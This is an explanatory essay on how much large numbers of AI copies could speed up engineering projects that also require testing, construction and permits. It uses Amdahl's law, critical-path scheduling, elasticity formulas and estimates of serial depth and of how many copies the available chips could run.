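# How far many AI copies could shorten engineering projects that also need manufacturing

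## The claim and the ideas needed to test it

A large engineering project, such as a power station, a new aircraft or a chip factory, requires both thinking work and physical work. Thinking work involves only handling information, such as design, analysis, proof, programming and planning. Physical work moves or changes matter, such as construction, machining, assembly and laboratory handling. Some forecasters expect AI systems to do the thinking work at expert level, with millions of copies (running instances of an AI model) working at once. The thinking work could then be finished in days, but the project would still have to wait for concrete to set and machines to arrive.

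The claim has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, thinking takes almost no time, so a project lasts only as long as its tests, deliveries and construction. In the weak form, thinking may still take weeks or months, but something physical takes longer. Neither form implies that the whole project finishes soon. To conclude that, forecasters also need an assumption about how long the physical work takes, and they do not always give one.

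*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, quotes the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research, but doubts that the world lacks these technologies mainly because it has too few brilliant workers. To test that assumption, Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology, stating how many AI workers exist and how fast they run, and estimating how long they would need to develop it. It could think of only one public analysis of that kind.

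### Why thinking can multiply first

A company that wants another expert engineer has to hire one or spend years training one, but it can start another copy of a trained AI model as soon as it has chips to run it on. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, count this among the main advantages of digital intelligence and point out that the copy inherits the original's memory as well as its program. An operator could train one specialist on extensive simulated experience, start thousands of copies when the work peaks and halt them afterwards without loss. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that new copies can also share code and experiment logs without years of education or onboarding.

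Physical goods cannot be copied as quickly as AI systems. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast robots might build more robots, argues that millions of copies of an AI system can run as soon as its training ends. Factories would need years to make millions of humanoid robots, even after engineers had developed a perfect one. A complex factory also takes longer to build than an AI system takes to train. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that it takes about three months to train a leading AI model, many months to bring a new chip technology into existing factories and produce a stock of chips, and years to build new chip factories. The paper adds that AI might shorten all of these times.

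Chip factories also affect how many copies can run, because the copies run on chips. Starting a copy on an idle chip takes almost no time. Once every chip is busy, running more copies requires better software or more chips, and chips have a lead time, which is the time between ordering something and having it ready for use.

### Good and Drexler

The idea is much older than today's models. In *The Scientist Speculates*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1962) imagined educating a machine, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and more economical successor. In his scenario, science would then develop explosively, with "giant strides every month" on problems such as those in medicine.

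Three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good gave the argument its best-known form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This argument covers only design. Each new machine must also be built, which Good discusses mainly as a cost of ten dollars per artificial neuron. He expected the first such machine to require experiment as well as theory, since its builders would have to find the right parameters by successive approximation.

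K. Eric Drexler estimated how fast machines could do engineering design in *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book about molecular machinery. The anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), describes a block of brainlike circuits the size of a coffee mug that would run a million times faster than a brain and complete a human engineer's year of design work every ten seconds. The figures are consistent, since ten seconds at that speed equals ten million seconds, or about 2,800 hours, which is close to a year of eight-hour days. Drexler combines this speed with the AI pioneer John McCarthy's remark that one building could house the equivalent of ten thousand cooperating minds to envision "fast engineering teams".

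Drexler writes that experiments would slow these teams, but "not so much as one might expect". His argument depends on assemblers, hypothetical molecular machines that would build objects to precise specifications. With assemblers, designers could calculate how most things would behave, and would experiment only where that was faster or cheaper than calculation or where basic knowledge was missing. Assemblers would also build the apparatus without special orders or shipping, and could run a million ordinary experiments at once. An advanced spacesuit might be designed in the morning and finished by the afternoon.

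Without assemblers, most of this speed disappears. Drexler explains that engineers using ordinary materials have to run many experiments, because nobody can predict how a new alloy will behave when a machine forges it and then bends it ten million times. At ten bends a second, that test takes more than eleven days, however quickly someone designed the alloy. The coffee-mug computer is also a product of assemblers. Drexler's forecast therefore combines fast thinking with a revolution in manufacturing, and it lends little support to anyone who expects only the fast thinking.

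His fast machine also differs from the AI systems in the present claim because it gains most of its advantage from serial speed, meaning how fast one copy completes a chain of thought compared with a human expert. The present claim relies instead on the number of copies. A million copies working at ordinary speed have to divide a problem among themselves, which a single mind working a million times faster doesn't have to do, and not every problem can be divided that way.

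### Amdahl's law and the critical path

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl explained why adding processors to a computer brings limited returns: any part of a program that the processors cannot share still takes its full time. The same arithmetic applies to projects. Suppose that thinking fills a fraction p of a project's duration and that AI makes the thinking s times faster. If the stages follow one another and the rest of the work takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by

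speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), however large s becomes. If thinking takes half of a project's time (p = 0.5), the project can go at most twice as fast. A tenfold speed-up requires thinking to take at least 90 per cent of the time.

A hypothetical 60-month project has three consecutive stages: 24 months of design, 12 of testing and 24 of building. If only the design counts as thinking, p is 24/60, or 0.4.

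| Speed of design | Design (months) | Whole project (months) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 24 | 60 | 1.00 |
| 4 times faster | 6 | 42 | 1.43 |
| 10 times faster | 2.4 | 38.4 | 1.56 |
| 100 times faster | 0.24 | 36.24 | 1.66 |
| Instant | 0 | 36 | 1.67 |

If design were instant, the project would take 36 months instead of 60, a speed-up of 1.67. Making design four times faster would save 18 of the 24 months that instant design would save. Design would then take six months, less than either testing or building, which is enough to satisfy the weak claim. For a project like this one, it hardly matters whether the copies finish the design in a day or a month, because the difference is less than 3% of the total time.

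The two claims differ greatly when a project is almost all thinking. If thinking takes up 99 per cent of a 60-month software project, doing it four times as fast leaves more than 15 months of work, while doing it instantly leaves about 18 days.

Amdahl's arithmetic treats the other 36 months of the example as fixed, but better thinking may shorten them too. Careful simulation might remove a round of tests, or a simpler design might be faster to build. If abundant thinking made design instant, halved the testing time and cut the building time by a quarter, the project would take 24 months and the speed-up would rise to 2.5. For projects heavy in construction, then, the effect of thinking on the physical stages can matter as much as the time the thinking takes.

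In the short run, some physical steps take a minimum amount of time regardless of effort. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory that wants to raise its productivity. Adding any number of today's engineers with today's tools will not double productivity within ten minutes, because someone has to identify improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds. A sufficiently accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once. Better tools could also make rebuilding the factory much faster, so the minimum time falls as technology improves.

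In most projects, some tasks must wait for others and the rest can proceed at the same time, so planners draw the tasks as a network. The chain of dependent tasks that takes the longest is called the critical path, and it sets the project's shortest possible duration. Shortening a task that is not on this path does not make the project finish sooner.

Suppose the 60-month project also needs a new power connection, which takes the utility 30 months to install, and building cannot start without it. The utility can begin on the first day, alongside the designers. Design and testing together take 36 months, so the connection is ready in time and the project still lasts 60 months. If design were instant, testing would end after 12 months, but the builders would have to wait for the connection until month 30 and would finish in month 54. Instant design would save six months instead of 24. If the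 connection took 40 months, the project would last 64 months whether or not AI made design instant.

Once design became fast, the critical path ran through the utility's work instead of the design work. An estimate that subtracts thinking time from the current schedule, without checking which sequence of tasks then becomes the longest, will overstate the time saved.

### When more thinking can stand in for something scarce

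Amdahl's law leaves no room for replacing one kind of work with another. Engineers do this all the time: they simulate a crash instead of wrecking a car, or plan deliveries so well that fewer cranes stand idle. Economists describe such trade-offs with a constant-elasticity formula:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is output, which for a project can mean its pace. K is the scarce input, such as test rigs or construction capacity, and L is thinking. The weight given to the scarce input is a, which lies between 0 and 1, and r measures how easily one input can replace the other. When r is below zero, the inputs are complements, so more of one helps little while the other stays scarce.

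The formula then limits how much thinking alone can raise output. If L grows without limit while K stays fixed, L^r shrinks towards zero because r is negative. The second term vanishes, leaving a ceiling of [aK^r]^(1/r), or a^(1/r) times K. If a = 0.5 and both inputs start at 1, output also starts at 1, so the ceiling is a 2-fold gain at r = −1 and a 32-fold gain at r = −0.2.

Amdahl's law is the case of this formula in which r = −1 and K = 1. The expression then becomes 1/(a + (1 − a)/L), where L is the speed of thinking and a is the share of time that faster thinking does not shorten. In the 60-month project, a is 0.6, so the limit on the speed-up is again 1.67. Values of r between −1 and 0 describe projects in which extra thinking can partly replace tests or construction capacity. As r falls far below −1, output depends almost entirely on the scarcer input, and extra thinking adds almost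 nothing.

With a = 0.5 and K fixed at 1, the gains from more thinking work out as follows.

| r | 2 times the thinking | 10 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 23.6 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 1.41 | 3.0 | 17.6 | 109 | 1,024 |

Small differences in r decide the argument, but only when the amount of thinking increases enormously. Doubling the thinking raises output by 33 per cent at r = −1 and by 40 per cent at r = −0.2, a difference that could easily be missed in real data. A millionfold increase doubles output at r = −1 and multiplies it by almost 24 at r = −0.2.

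According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which applies the formula to AI research with computing power as the scarce input, economic estimates of r run from about −1.2 to −0.15, but the underlying data often cover only about a twofold variation in the ratio of labour to capital. Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate for American manufacturing corresponds to r of about −0.4, which gives a ceiling a little below six. Applying any of these estimates to millions of AI copies assumes the formula holds far outside the range in which anyone has tested it.

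Forethought expects r to lie between −0.2 and 0 for AI research, closer to zero than most estimates. It argues that economists' figures reflect the effect of adding workers but miss the effect of making them smarter or faster. Estimates over longer periods also tend to show weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms need time to invent production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Fast AI systems might reorganise a research laboratory in days or weeks.

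These reasons are weaker for a project that involves physical construction. AI researchers can run smaller experiments or stop them early, but Forethought itself sees no clear equivalent to smaller experiments in a washing-machine factory. Reorganising a factory may also mean ordering new machines, each with its own lead time. Without specific evidence that something can replace the physical work, an estimate for a construction project should start from the lower ceilings, and anyone claiming a thirtyfold gain should name the tests or building work that extra thinking would replace.

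To estimate how long a project would take with many AI copies, we first sort its work into thinking, testing, building and waiting. We then work out how fast the copies could do the thinking and which physical delays would remain. Finally, we add up the time along the longest remaining chain of dependent steps.

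## Sorting a project's work into thinking, testing, building and waiting

Any estimate has to begin with a definite project. In July 2026, Epoch AI proposed first defining one technology concretely, then fixing assumptions about the AI, and then estimating the time or resources the AI would need.

Epoch AI's example of a concretely defined technology is a self-replicating interstellar probe, a machine that can land in a new star system, build copies of itself from local materials and launch them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light. An estimator can work from this definition, unlike "advanced space travel", because it implies a mine, a factory and a launcher. The assumptions about AI can be just as specific, including which robots or other equipment the AIs control. A forecaster might suppose that each AI can replace a remote worker and needs one H100, a type of data-centre chip,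 to run. Epoch AI also wants forecasters to vary these assumptions, for instance by comparing AIs that work at human speed with AIs that work a hundred times faster.

Economists more often ask how much AI would raise GDP. If growth became ten times faster, a century of progress might fit into a decade. But Epoch AI points out that we could not infer from even a hundredfold rise in world GDP whether people could travel to the stars or upload their brains. GDP also depends on prices, which full automation would disrupt. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) measures physical output instead, because once machines make more machines, goods become so cheap that today's prices are a poor guide to how much is being built.

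Epoch AI cites two successes in reply to critics who think the future is too uncertain for this sort of exercise. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket first reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels such as hydrogen and oxygen could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel and that gunpowder could not. Arthur C. Clarke described a worldwide communications network of three satellites fixed above the equator about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits that it chose these cases to make its point, and that the record might look much worse if it included every failed attempt. It also says that showing a plausible route to a technology, given enough resources, is easier than predicting when it will arrive.

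That reply is convincing about whether something can be built, but less so about how long it would take, which the forecaster has to estimate in the last step of the procedure. Nobody could have predicted a wait of 41 years from Tsiolkovsky's equation. Epoch AI has a better answer to critics who say that nobody can model superintelligence. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could develop a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. An estimate for expert-level AI therefore gives the longest plausible time for anything more capable. To make that estimate, the forecaster needs a list of tasks.

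### Listing and sorting the tasks

Project planners already have a method for listing a project's work. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommends in its *Schedule Assessment Guide* (2015) that planners start from a work breakdown structure, which details the work a project requires. They should include work by the owner, the contractors and the government, then link each activity to the ones that must come before it, and record the people and equipment it needs and how long it will take. GAO's *Capturing All Effort* warns that if activities are missing, nobody can be certain that the order of work or the critical path is right.

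Forecasts about AI are especially likely to leave out parts of a project. A task list compiled from an engineering firm's timesheets would include every hour of drawing and calculation, but not the months a utility takes to install a power connection.

An entry such as "build the foundations" is too broad to classify because it covers soil tests, calculations, excavation and an inspector's visit. The planner should keep dividing entries until each is mainly one kind of work. Five kinds are enough for most projects, as the example of a road bridge shows.

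| Kind of work | Example from a road bridge | What sets the time |
|---|---|---|
| Pure thinking | Choosing the type of bridge, calculating loads, preparing drawings | The length of the chain of reasoning; the speed and number of copies |
| Thinking that needs computation | Simulating the flow of wind around the deck | Computing power and the efficiency of the software |
| Physical tests | Drilling for soil samples; crushing concrete samples after 28 days | Access to the site, test equipment and the process under test |
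| Fabrication and construction | Rolling steel, driving piles, casting the deck | Machines, crews, materials and the order of assembly |
| Waiting for people or permits | An environmental permit; the client's choice between two designs | Other people's workloads and legal notice periods |

A task's category depends on what would stop a capable engineer with a computer, an internet connection and all the existing data from finishing it today. If only the thinking takes time, the task is pure thinking. If the engineer has set up a simulation and is waiting for the result, the task needs computation. Adding AI copies may not speed up that simulation, and may slow it down if they run on the same chips.

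If the engineer needs a fact that nobody has measured, such as the strength of the soil under one of the piers, somebody has to run a test. Tests and construction are both physical work. Existing data or a good simulation can sometimes replace a test, because a test produces information, but they can't replace building the pier.

Permits need their own category because the applicant's AI cannot make the authority's decision. If the authority also used AI, its officials might read the application much faster, and that part of the delay would count as thinking, but a 30-day public comment period would still last 30 days.

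*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) makes a similar distinction in a mathematical model of how much human effort AI-assisted work requires. The model covers only the cognitive effort of specifying a task, dividing it up, checking the result and correcting mistakes. Liang treats laboratory experiments, clinical trials, hardware deployment and regulatory approval as separate sources of delay.

The model also gives planners a reason to record how someone will check each thinking task. AI agents can revise software repeatedly against automatic tests, but a choice of product strategy may need a person's judgement. Suppose a bridge design involves 10,000 decisions and the client wants a human engineer to review one in twenty, at ten minutes each. The review takes about 83 hours, or two working weeks for one engineer, however many AI copies produced the design. That time counts as waiting for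 people. The client could shorten it by hiring more reviewers or trusting the AI with more decisions.

### Jobs that mix several kinds

Job titles are a poor guide to the kind of work a job involves. O*NET OnLine, a US Department of Labor website, lists 17 tasks for civil engineers. They calculate loads and design structures on a computer, but they also test soils, inspect sites and direct construction. In the accompanying survey, 75% of respondents worked indoors in a controlled environment every day, and 76% spent more than half their time sitting. From these figures, a forecaster might reasonably class civil engineering as desk work and overlook the tasks most likely to delay construction.

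A site engineer's job shows how to divide the work. Before a crew pours concrete, the engineer checks the steel bars that will reinforce it against the drawings. The comparison is thinking, but a person, or perhaps just a camera, has to look at the bars. A named person may also have to give permission to pour. None of this can start until the crew has placed the bars.

If the bridge needs 40 pours, one after another, and each check delays the crew by half a day, instant checks would save at most 20 working days. The engineer may have spent two years on the project, but most of that time overlapped with construction. The planner should therefore divide the engineer's hours among the five kinds of work and place each piece where it occurs in the schedule. If a task cannot be split, the planner should classify it by the part that AI cannot speed up.

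### Binder's breakdown of industrial work

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, has sorted tasks in a similar way for a whole industrial economy, to find out what work machines would have to take over for industry to reproduce itself without human labour. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's series modelling the growth of such an economy, derives the economy's mix of industries from US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. Construction rises from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Consumer goods and most services almost vanish.

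Binder then broke down the occupations this economy needs into the detailed work activities listed in O*NET, the Department of Labor's occupational database, and weighted each activity by the number of people who perform it. More than half of the work was either unnecessary or possible remotely. Operating machines such as cars and cranes, where a person supplies the perception and control signals, makes up 6%. Another 8% requires only perception, such as reading an instrument or judging whether a part is sound. The remaining 33% requires movement and manual dexterity. About half of this manual work is in factories, 32% is outdoors, and 18% is maintenance and repair.

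These figures suggest that even heavy industry involves a lot of information handling. But the remote tasks are mostly routine data collection, paperwork and coordination. Binder assumes that the machines have already been designed and leaves out research, so the calculation describes the labour of running and expanding industry. Developing a new aircraft engine would involve much more design and testing.

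The percentages also don't measure time on a schedule. Data about workers leave out delays such as waiting for concrete to harden or a ship to cross the Pacific, because nobody is employed to wait. A fatigue test that runs for eleven days may need a technician for only an hour. Using Binder's "more than half" in Amdahl's formula as the fraction of a project spent thinking would therefore mistake a share of labour for a share of the project's duration.

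The method is also an incomplete measure of labour, because the database shows how often people do a task but not how long it takes. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) point this out in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*. They assume that every task within an occupation takes the same amount of time each time it is done, and accept that this may undercount rare but lengthy "deep work". For example, an engineer might answer email on 260 days a year and carry out four structural analyses. The analyses would make up 1.5% of the work by frequency, but 83% of the time if the email takes 15 minutes a day and each analysis takes 80 hours. Binder's weighting has a related problem, since an activity that many people do briefly can count as much as one that fills their day.

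The results also depend on who sorts the tasks and by what standard. An earlier study from Epoch AI used the language model GPT-4o to label the tasks of US occupations and found that people could do about 34% of them remotely. Only 13% of occupations had five main tasks that could all be done remotely. The economists Dingel and Neiman had estimated that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, but they were asking what was possible in a pandemic, when standards were looser. Binder's figure is higher than both, which is surprising for an economy made up of heavy industry. This may be partly because it includes tasks that an automated economy would drop. Since the estimates differ this much, a planner should reclassify the doubtful tasks and see whether the project's estimated duration changes much.

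Adding up separate tasks also ignores how they depend on one another, so a job may be more than the sum of its tasks, as Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026) argue in _Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System_. They also observe that people who know a job well may know little about AI, and that AI experts may not understand the job. Both problems apply to engineering projects. A calculation and a test may each take a day, but if engineers have to alternate between them, doing each ten times, the work takes 20 days.

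### Drexler's stages of implementation

Drexler's essay *The Platform* divides a project differently, into five stages from a first idea to a system in use. The stages overlap, and most contain several kinds of work.

| Stage | What happens | Main kinds of work |
|---|---|---|
| Design | People or AI systems generate and evaluate alternatives | Thinking, with or without heavy computation |
| Development | Engineers test prototypes and refine the design | Thinking, tests and fabrication in turn |
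| Production | Factories make the physical product | Fabrication, preceded by the design of the factory |
| Deployment | People put the system to use | Transport, installation, training and permits |
| Adaptation | Engineers modify the system in the light of experience | Anything from a software change to a new project |

The stages help a planner notice missing tasks. For example, a forecast that ends with a finished design covers only the first stage. The stages also show why it matters how the project is defined, because a single working prototype may be possible years before a thousand units are in use.

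Drexler thinks that AI can eventually speed up every stage. In production, for example, it could design specialised machines that work faster and more cheaply than robots. One existing type of assembly machine makes more than 300 million units of a product a year, but it can make nothing else. Drexler also notes that a production system must itself be designed, developed and produced. A planner who counts on having such a machine therefore has to add the time needed to design, test and build it.

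### Costs, and lists that change

A task's share of a project's cost can differ from its share of the time, so using a budget in place of a detailed schedule can cause errors, though budgets are often easier to find. If design made up only 10% of the cost of the 60-month example project, putting that share into Amdahl's formula would give a maximum speed-up of 1.11 instead of 1.67. A task's cost share can also overstate its time share when many people work at once. A hundred designers working for one month cost about as much as ten working for ten months, but they take a tenth of the time.

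Cost can be an unreliable measure even of labour. Bouquet and Sheffi find that the tasks exposed to software built on language models account for about 52% of the US wage bill but only 42% of employment. People who do these tasks tend to earn more, so their share of the cost overstates their share of the work.

The list of tasks may also change once thinking becomes cheap, because some physical work could move or disappear. Builders already install whole power rooms assembled and tested in a factory, which takes fiddly work away from the site. Binder expects designers to go further by using equipment fittings that machines can easily join and laying out cables where robots can reach them. Designers could do this today, but the extra design work is easier to justify when it costs almost nothing.

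Extra thinking can also create physical work. If AI copies produce 20 promising designs a week and the test rig can handle two, after ten weeks the team has 200 designs and 20 test results. The team must either choose more carefully what to test or build more rigs, which adds construction to the project.

A planner can keep two task lists, one for the project as engineers would run it now and one for how they would run it with abundant thinking from AI copies. Every difference between the lists should be a named task with its own duration. "AI will simplify construction" is too vague to include, but an experienced builder can check a claim like "the factory will wire the control room before delivery, saving six weeks on site."

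## How many copies can run and how far a problem can be divided among them

The time a project's thinking takes depends on how many copies work on it and how fast each one works. A copy with serial speed s does in an hour what takes a human expert s hours. If N such copies could share the work perfectly, together they would do N × s hours of human work every hour. A hundred copies at s = 50 would then match 5,000 copies at human speed. The hundred fast copies are usually better, though, because many steps can't start until earlier ones are done, and fast copies finish each step sooner.

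### How many copies the chips can run

Most estimates of how many AI copies can run start with tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) compared the number of tokens that OpenAI's models process in a day with the number a person processes while reading, thinking and writing. The text of the Epoch AI article gives a result of 7 million "digital workers", but the abstract gives tens of millions. These workers could do only the narrow set of tasks that AI had mastered by October 2025.

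One can also estimate how many copies could run from the number of chips. Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimates that one H100 does about as much work in half an hour as a human expert does in an hour, on tasks that models can already do. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's installed chips were equivalent to about 4 million H100s, so they could have supplied at most 8 million hours of expert work per hour. By comparison, the world has roughly a billion knowledge workers. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that there were 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026, assuming each generates 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month, or 100 per second.

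These results are inconsistent, even though the numbers are similar. If one company could run 7 million workers in 2025, the whole world should have been able to run far more than 6.8 million a few months later. The estimates are probably based on different numbers of tokens per hour of human work, and nobody has settled the right number. They are also estimates of N × s rather than N, so 8 million hours of work per hour could come from 8 million copies at human speed or from 160,000 copies at s = 50.

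Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect that once AI systems match top human researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's computing power will sustain the equivalent of at least millions of them. Effective compute, which accounts for both more chips and more efficient software, rises about tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, the same money would run 18 times as many artificial researchers after little more than a year. Present use is far smaller. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the heaviest 1% of daily users inside the company were generating more than 60 hours of agent work a day by June 2026, which equals two or three agents running around the clock.

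A large number of human-equivalent copies may still lack the ability a task requires. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that the usual models of research let quantity make up for quality, so they imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. A planner should therefore count only copies that can do the task.

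For a single project, the number of copies depends on how many chips its owner can get. Suppose a firm rents 100,000 H100s. At Milkweed's rate, they would do 200,000 hours of expert work per hour, which is enough for 4,000 copies at s = 50. A design that needs a million hours of work would take those copies five hours if they could divide it perfectly.

The firm could probably afford the copies, too. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* puts the annual revenue of the main AI providers at about $90 billion. That is about $1,100 a month for each of 6.8 million AI workers, or $19 per million tokens written. At that price, a million hours of work would cost about $7 million, compared with $100 million for engineers at $100 an hour. The price is rough because some of the revenue pays for things other than expert work.

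### Faster copies or more copies

Running each copy faster usually means running fewer of them. To produce the next token, a chip has to read the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the model) from memory, which takes about as long for one copy as for a hundred. Operators therefore run many copies together in a batch, so that they share each read. But every copy also needs its own calculation and memory traffic, so adding copies to a batch slows the others.

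Suppose that reading the parameters takes 10 milliseconds and each copy adds 0.1 milliseconds.

| Copies in the batch | Time per step (ms) | Tokens per second for each copy | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 99 | 99 |
| 10 | 11 | 91 | 909 |
| 100 | 20 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 110 | 9 | 9,091 |

Cutting the batch from 100 copies to 10 makes each copy 1.8 times faster but reduces total output by 82%. No batch size would get a copy beyond 100 tokens per second on this hardware. To exceed that speed, the operator would have to spread the model over more chips or use a smaller model.

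According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, a 2026 estimate of how many tokens the world's chips could produce, users of the open model Kimi K2.6 expect at least 35 output tokens per second. The estimate assumes that a human-equivalent worker needs 100 tokens per second. On that assumption, a copy producing 35 works at 0.35 times human speed (s = 0.35), and s = 50 would take 5,000 tokens per second. A different assumption about how many tokens equal an hour of human work would change both figures greatly, so it is safer to time the copies on complete tasks. If an engineer needs eight hours for a structural calculation and a copy needs one, s is 8 for that kind of work.

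Some forecasts assume much higher speeds. The 2025 essay *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes a hypothetical AI company that runs 200,000 researchers at 50 times human speed on 2 million H100s, or ten chips per researcher. The company keeps another 8 million H100s for other uses, mainly experiments. The essay treats one researcher at 50 times human speed as using the same compute as 50 at human speed, and ignores the compute the company could save by running them more slowly.

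### The shortest possible thinking time

Let W be the total thinking in a project and D its serial depth, the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Measure both in hours of human expert work. The thinking then takes at least

T ≥ max( W/(N × s), D/s )

The total work, W, and the longest chain of steps that must be done in order, D, each set a minimum on how long the copies take to finish. For example, a project might have W = 1,000,000 hours and D = 4,000 hours, with the copies running at speed s = 50.

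| Number of copies | All the work, shared perfectly (hours) | Longest chain (hours) | Shortest thinking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 80 | 2.3 years |
| 10 | 2,000 | 80 | 83 days |
| 100 | 200 | 80 | 8.3 days |
| 250 | 80 | 80 | 3.3 days |
| 1,000 | 20 | 80 | 3.3 days |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | 80 | 3.3 days |

A team of 100,000 copies has enough capacity to do a million hours of work in 12 minutes, but the thinking for this project would still take 80 hours, or more than three days, because it includes a chain of steps that must be done in order. Adding another 900,000 copies would not shorten that time.

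Extra copies stop lowering the bound once N reaches W/D, which is 250 here. Speed cancels out of that ratio, so the limit is the same however fast the copies run. At ten H100s each, 250 copies would need 2,500 chips, and 100,000 copies would need a million. One project of this size can't use the huge numbers of copies in forecasts, though they may matter for running thousands of projects at once.

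In practice a team needs some spare copies, because the work doesn't arrive evenly. The mathematician Ronald Graham showed in 1966 that if no machine sits idle while a task is ready, a job takes no longer than the sum of the two times in the formula. That is at most 160 hours with 250 copies and 88 hours with 2,500. This limit doesn't include the time copies spend communicating, but it suggests that a few thousand copies would finish in close to the minimum time.

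An operator with more chips than it needs should therefore use them to run copies faster rather than to run more copies. Suppose the hardware could run either 100,000 copies at s = 50 or 1,000 copies at s = 500. The smaller team has a tenth of the total capacity, but its shortest time is eight hours, compared with 80 for the larger team, because it needs two hours for the work and eight for the chain. At s = 5 the chain would take 33 days, however many copies the operator added.

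It is easy to count working hours twice when choosing s. The figure of 50 in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* already includes a factor of three because AI systems work day and night. Hour for hour, such a copy is about 17 times as fast as a person, so it would need 240 hours, or ten days of continuous work, to complete a chain of tasks that would take a person 4,000 hours. Putting 50 into the formula and also assuming that the copies run around the clock would count the factor of three twice and give about three days.

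D is harder to estimate than W because timesheets don't show which results people were waiting for, so a planner has to trace the chain of dependent tasks through the task list. If engineers must revise an aircraft wing 50 times, and the longest sequence of calculations in each revision takes 80 hours, D is 4,000 hours, even if 60 people work on every revision.

The copies can sometimes shorten the chain by working ahead. If a designer has to settle ten yes-or-no questions in order, because each analysis depends on the earlier answers, copies could analyse every question for every possible set of earlier answers at the same time, then discard the analyses that turn out not to apply. They would settle ten questions in the time it takes to settle one, but would need 1,023 analyses instead of ten. Working ahead can remove a few steps where the choices are limited, but each further question roughly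 doubles the number of analyses, and twenty questions would take more than a million.

### Duplicated effort

The lower bound assumes that no two copies do the same work. That is reasonable when a planner can list tasks, such as sizing 10,000 pipe supports, beforehand. When copies search for something unknown, such as a cheaper catalyst, several may try the same idea. Economists model the loss from this duplication by assuming that the rate of progress is proportional to N^λ, where N is the number of researchers and λ (lambda) is a constant. Doubling the rate takes twice as many researchers if λ = 1 and four times as many if λ = 0.5. With λ = 0.5, 10,000 copies make progress only 100 times as fast as one.

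| λ | 100 copies | 10,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.7 | 25 | 631 | 15,849 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 4.0 | 16 | 63 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

For a project that is mostly searching, a planner can replace N with N^λ in the lower bound. At λ = 0.5, the 100,000 copies in the example count as 316 and could do the million hours of work in 63 hours, so the 80-hour chain would still set the limit. At λ = 0.3, the copies count as 32, and the work would take 26 days.

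Few measured values of λ exist, because historical data usually show its effect only in combination with those of other parameters. Tadepalli writes the rate of technological progress as δR^λA^(1−β), where R is research effort, A is the level of technology, δ is a constant and β describes how much harder ideas become to find. If research effort grew by 10% a year and technology by 5%, for example, λ = 1 with β = 2 would fit the record as well as λ = 0.25 with β = 0.5. After a sudden thousandfold increase in researchers, progress would immediately become 1,000 times faster under the first pair of values and 5.6 times faster under the second.

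Published estimates therefore usually concern the combined effect, known as the returns to research. Tadepalli's central estimate for the efficiency of AI systems is 1.07, within a range of 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, doubling all the research done so far slightly more than doubles efficiency. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. A planner cannot use any of these figures to work out how much a sudden increase in the number of copies would help.

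Forecasters have mostly assumed a value for the exponent that relates research labour to the rate of progress. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, it is about 0.7 for a company that grows from 800 to 4,000 researchers and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. According to Naam's 2026 essay *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, in the best-known model of an AI-driven software explosion, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Naam also calculates that, in the analysis by Chan and colleagues, doubling effective research labour raises the rate of software improvement 2.6 times, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.4. This is surprising because Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort among the frictions. However, effective labour can also include better and faster researchers, so the exponent may not reflect the effect of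 adding copies alone.

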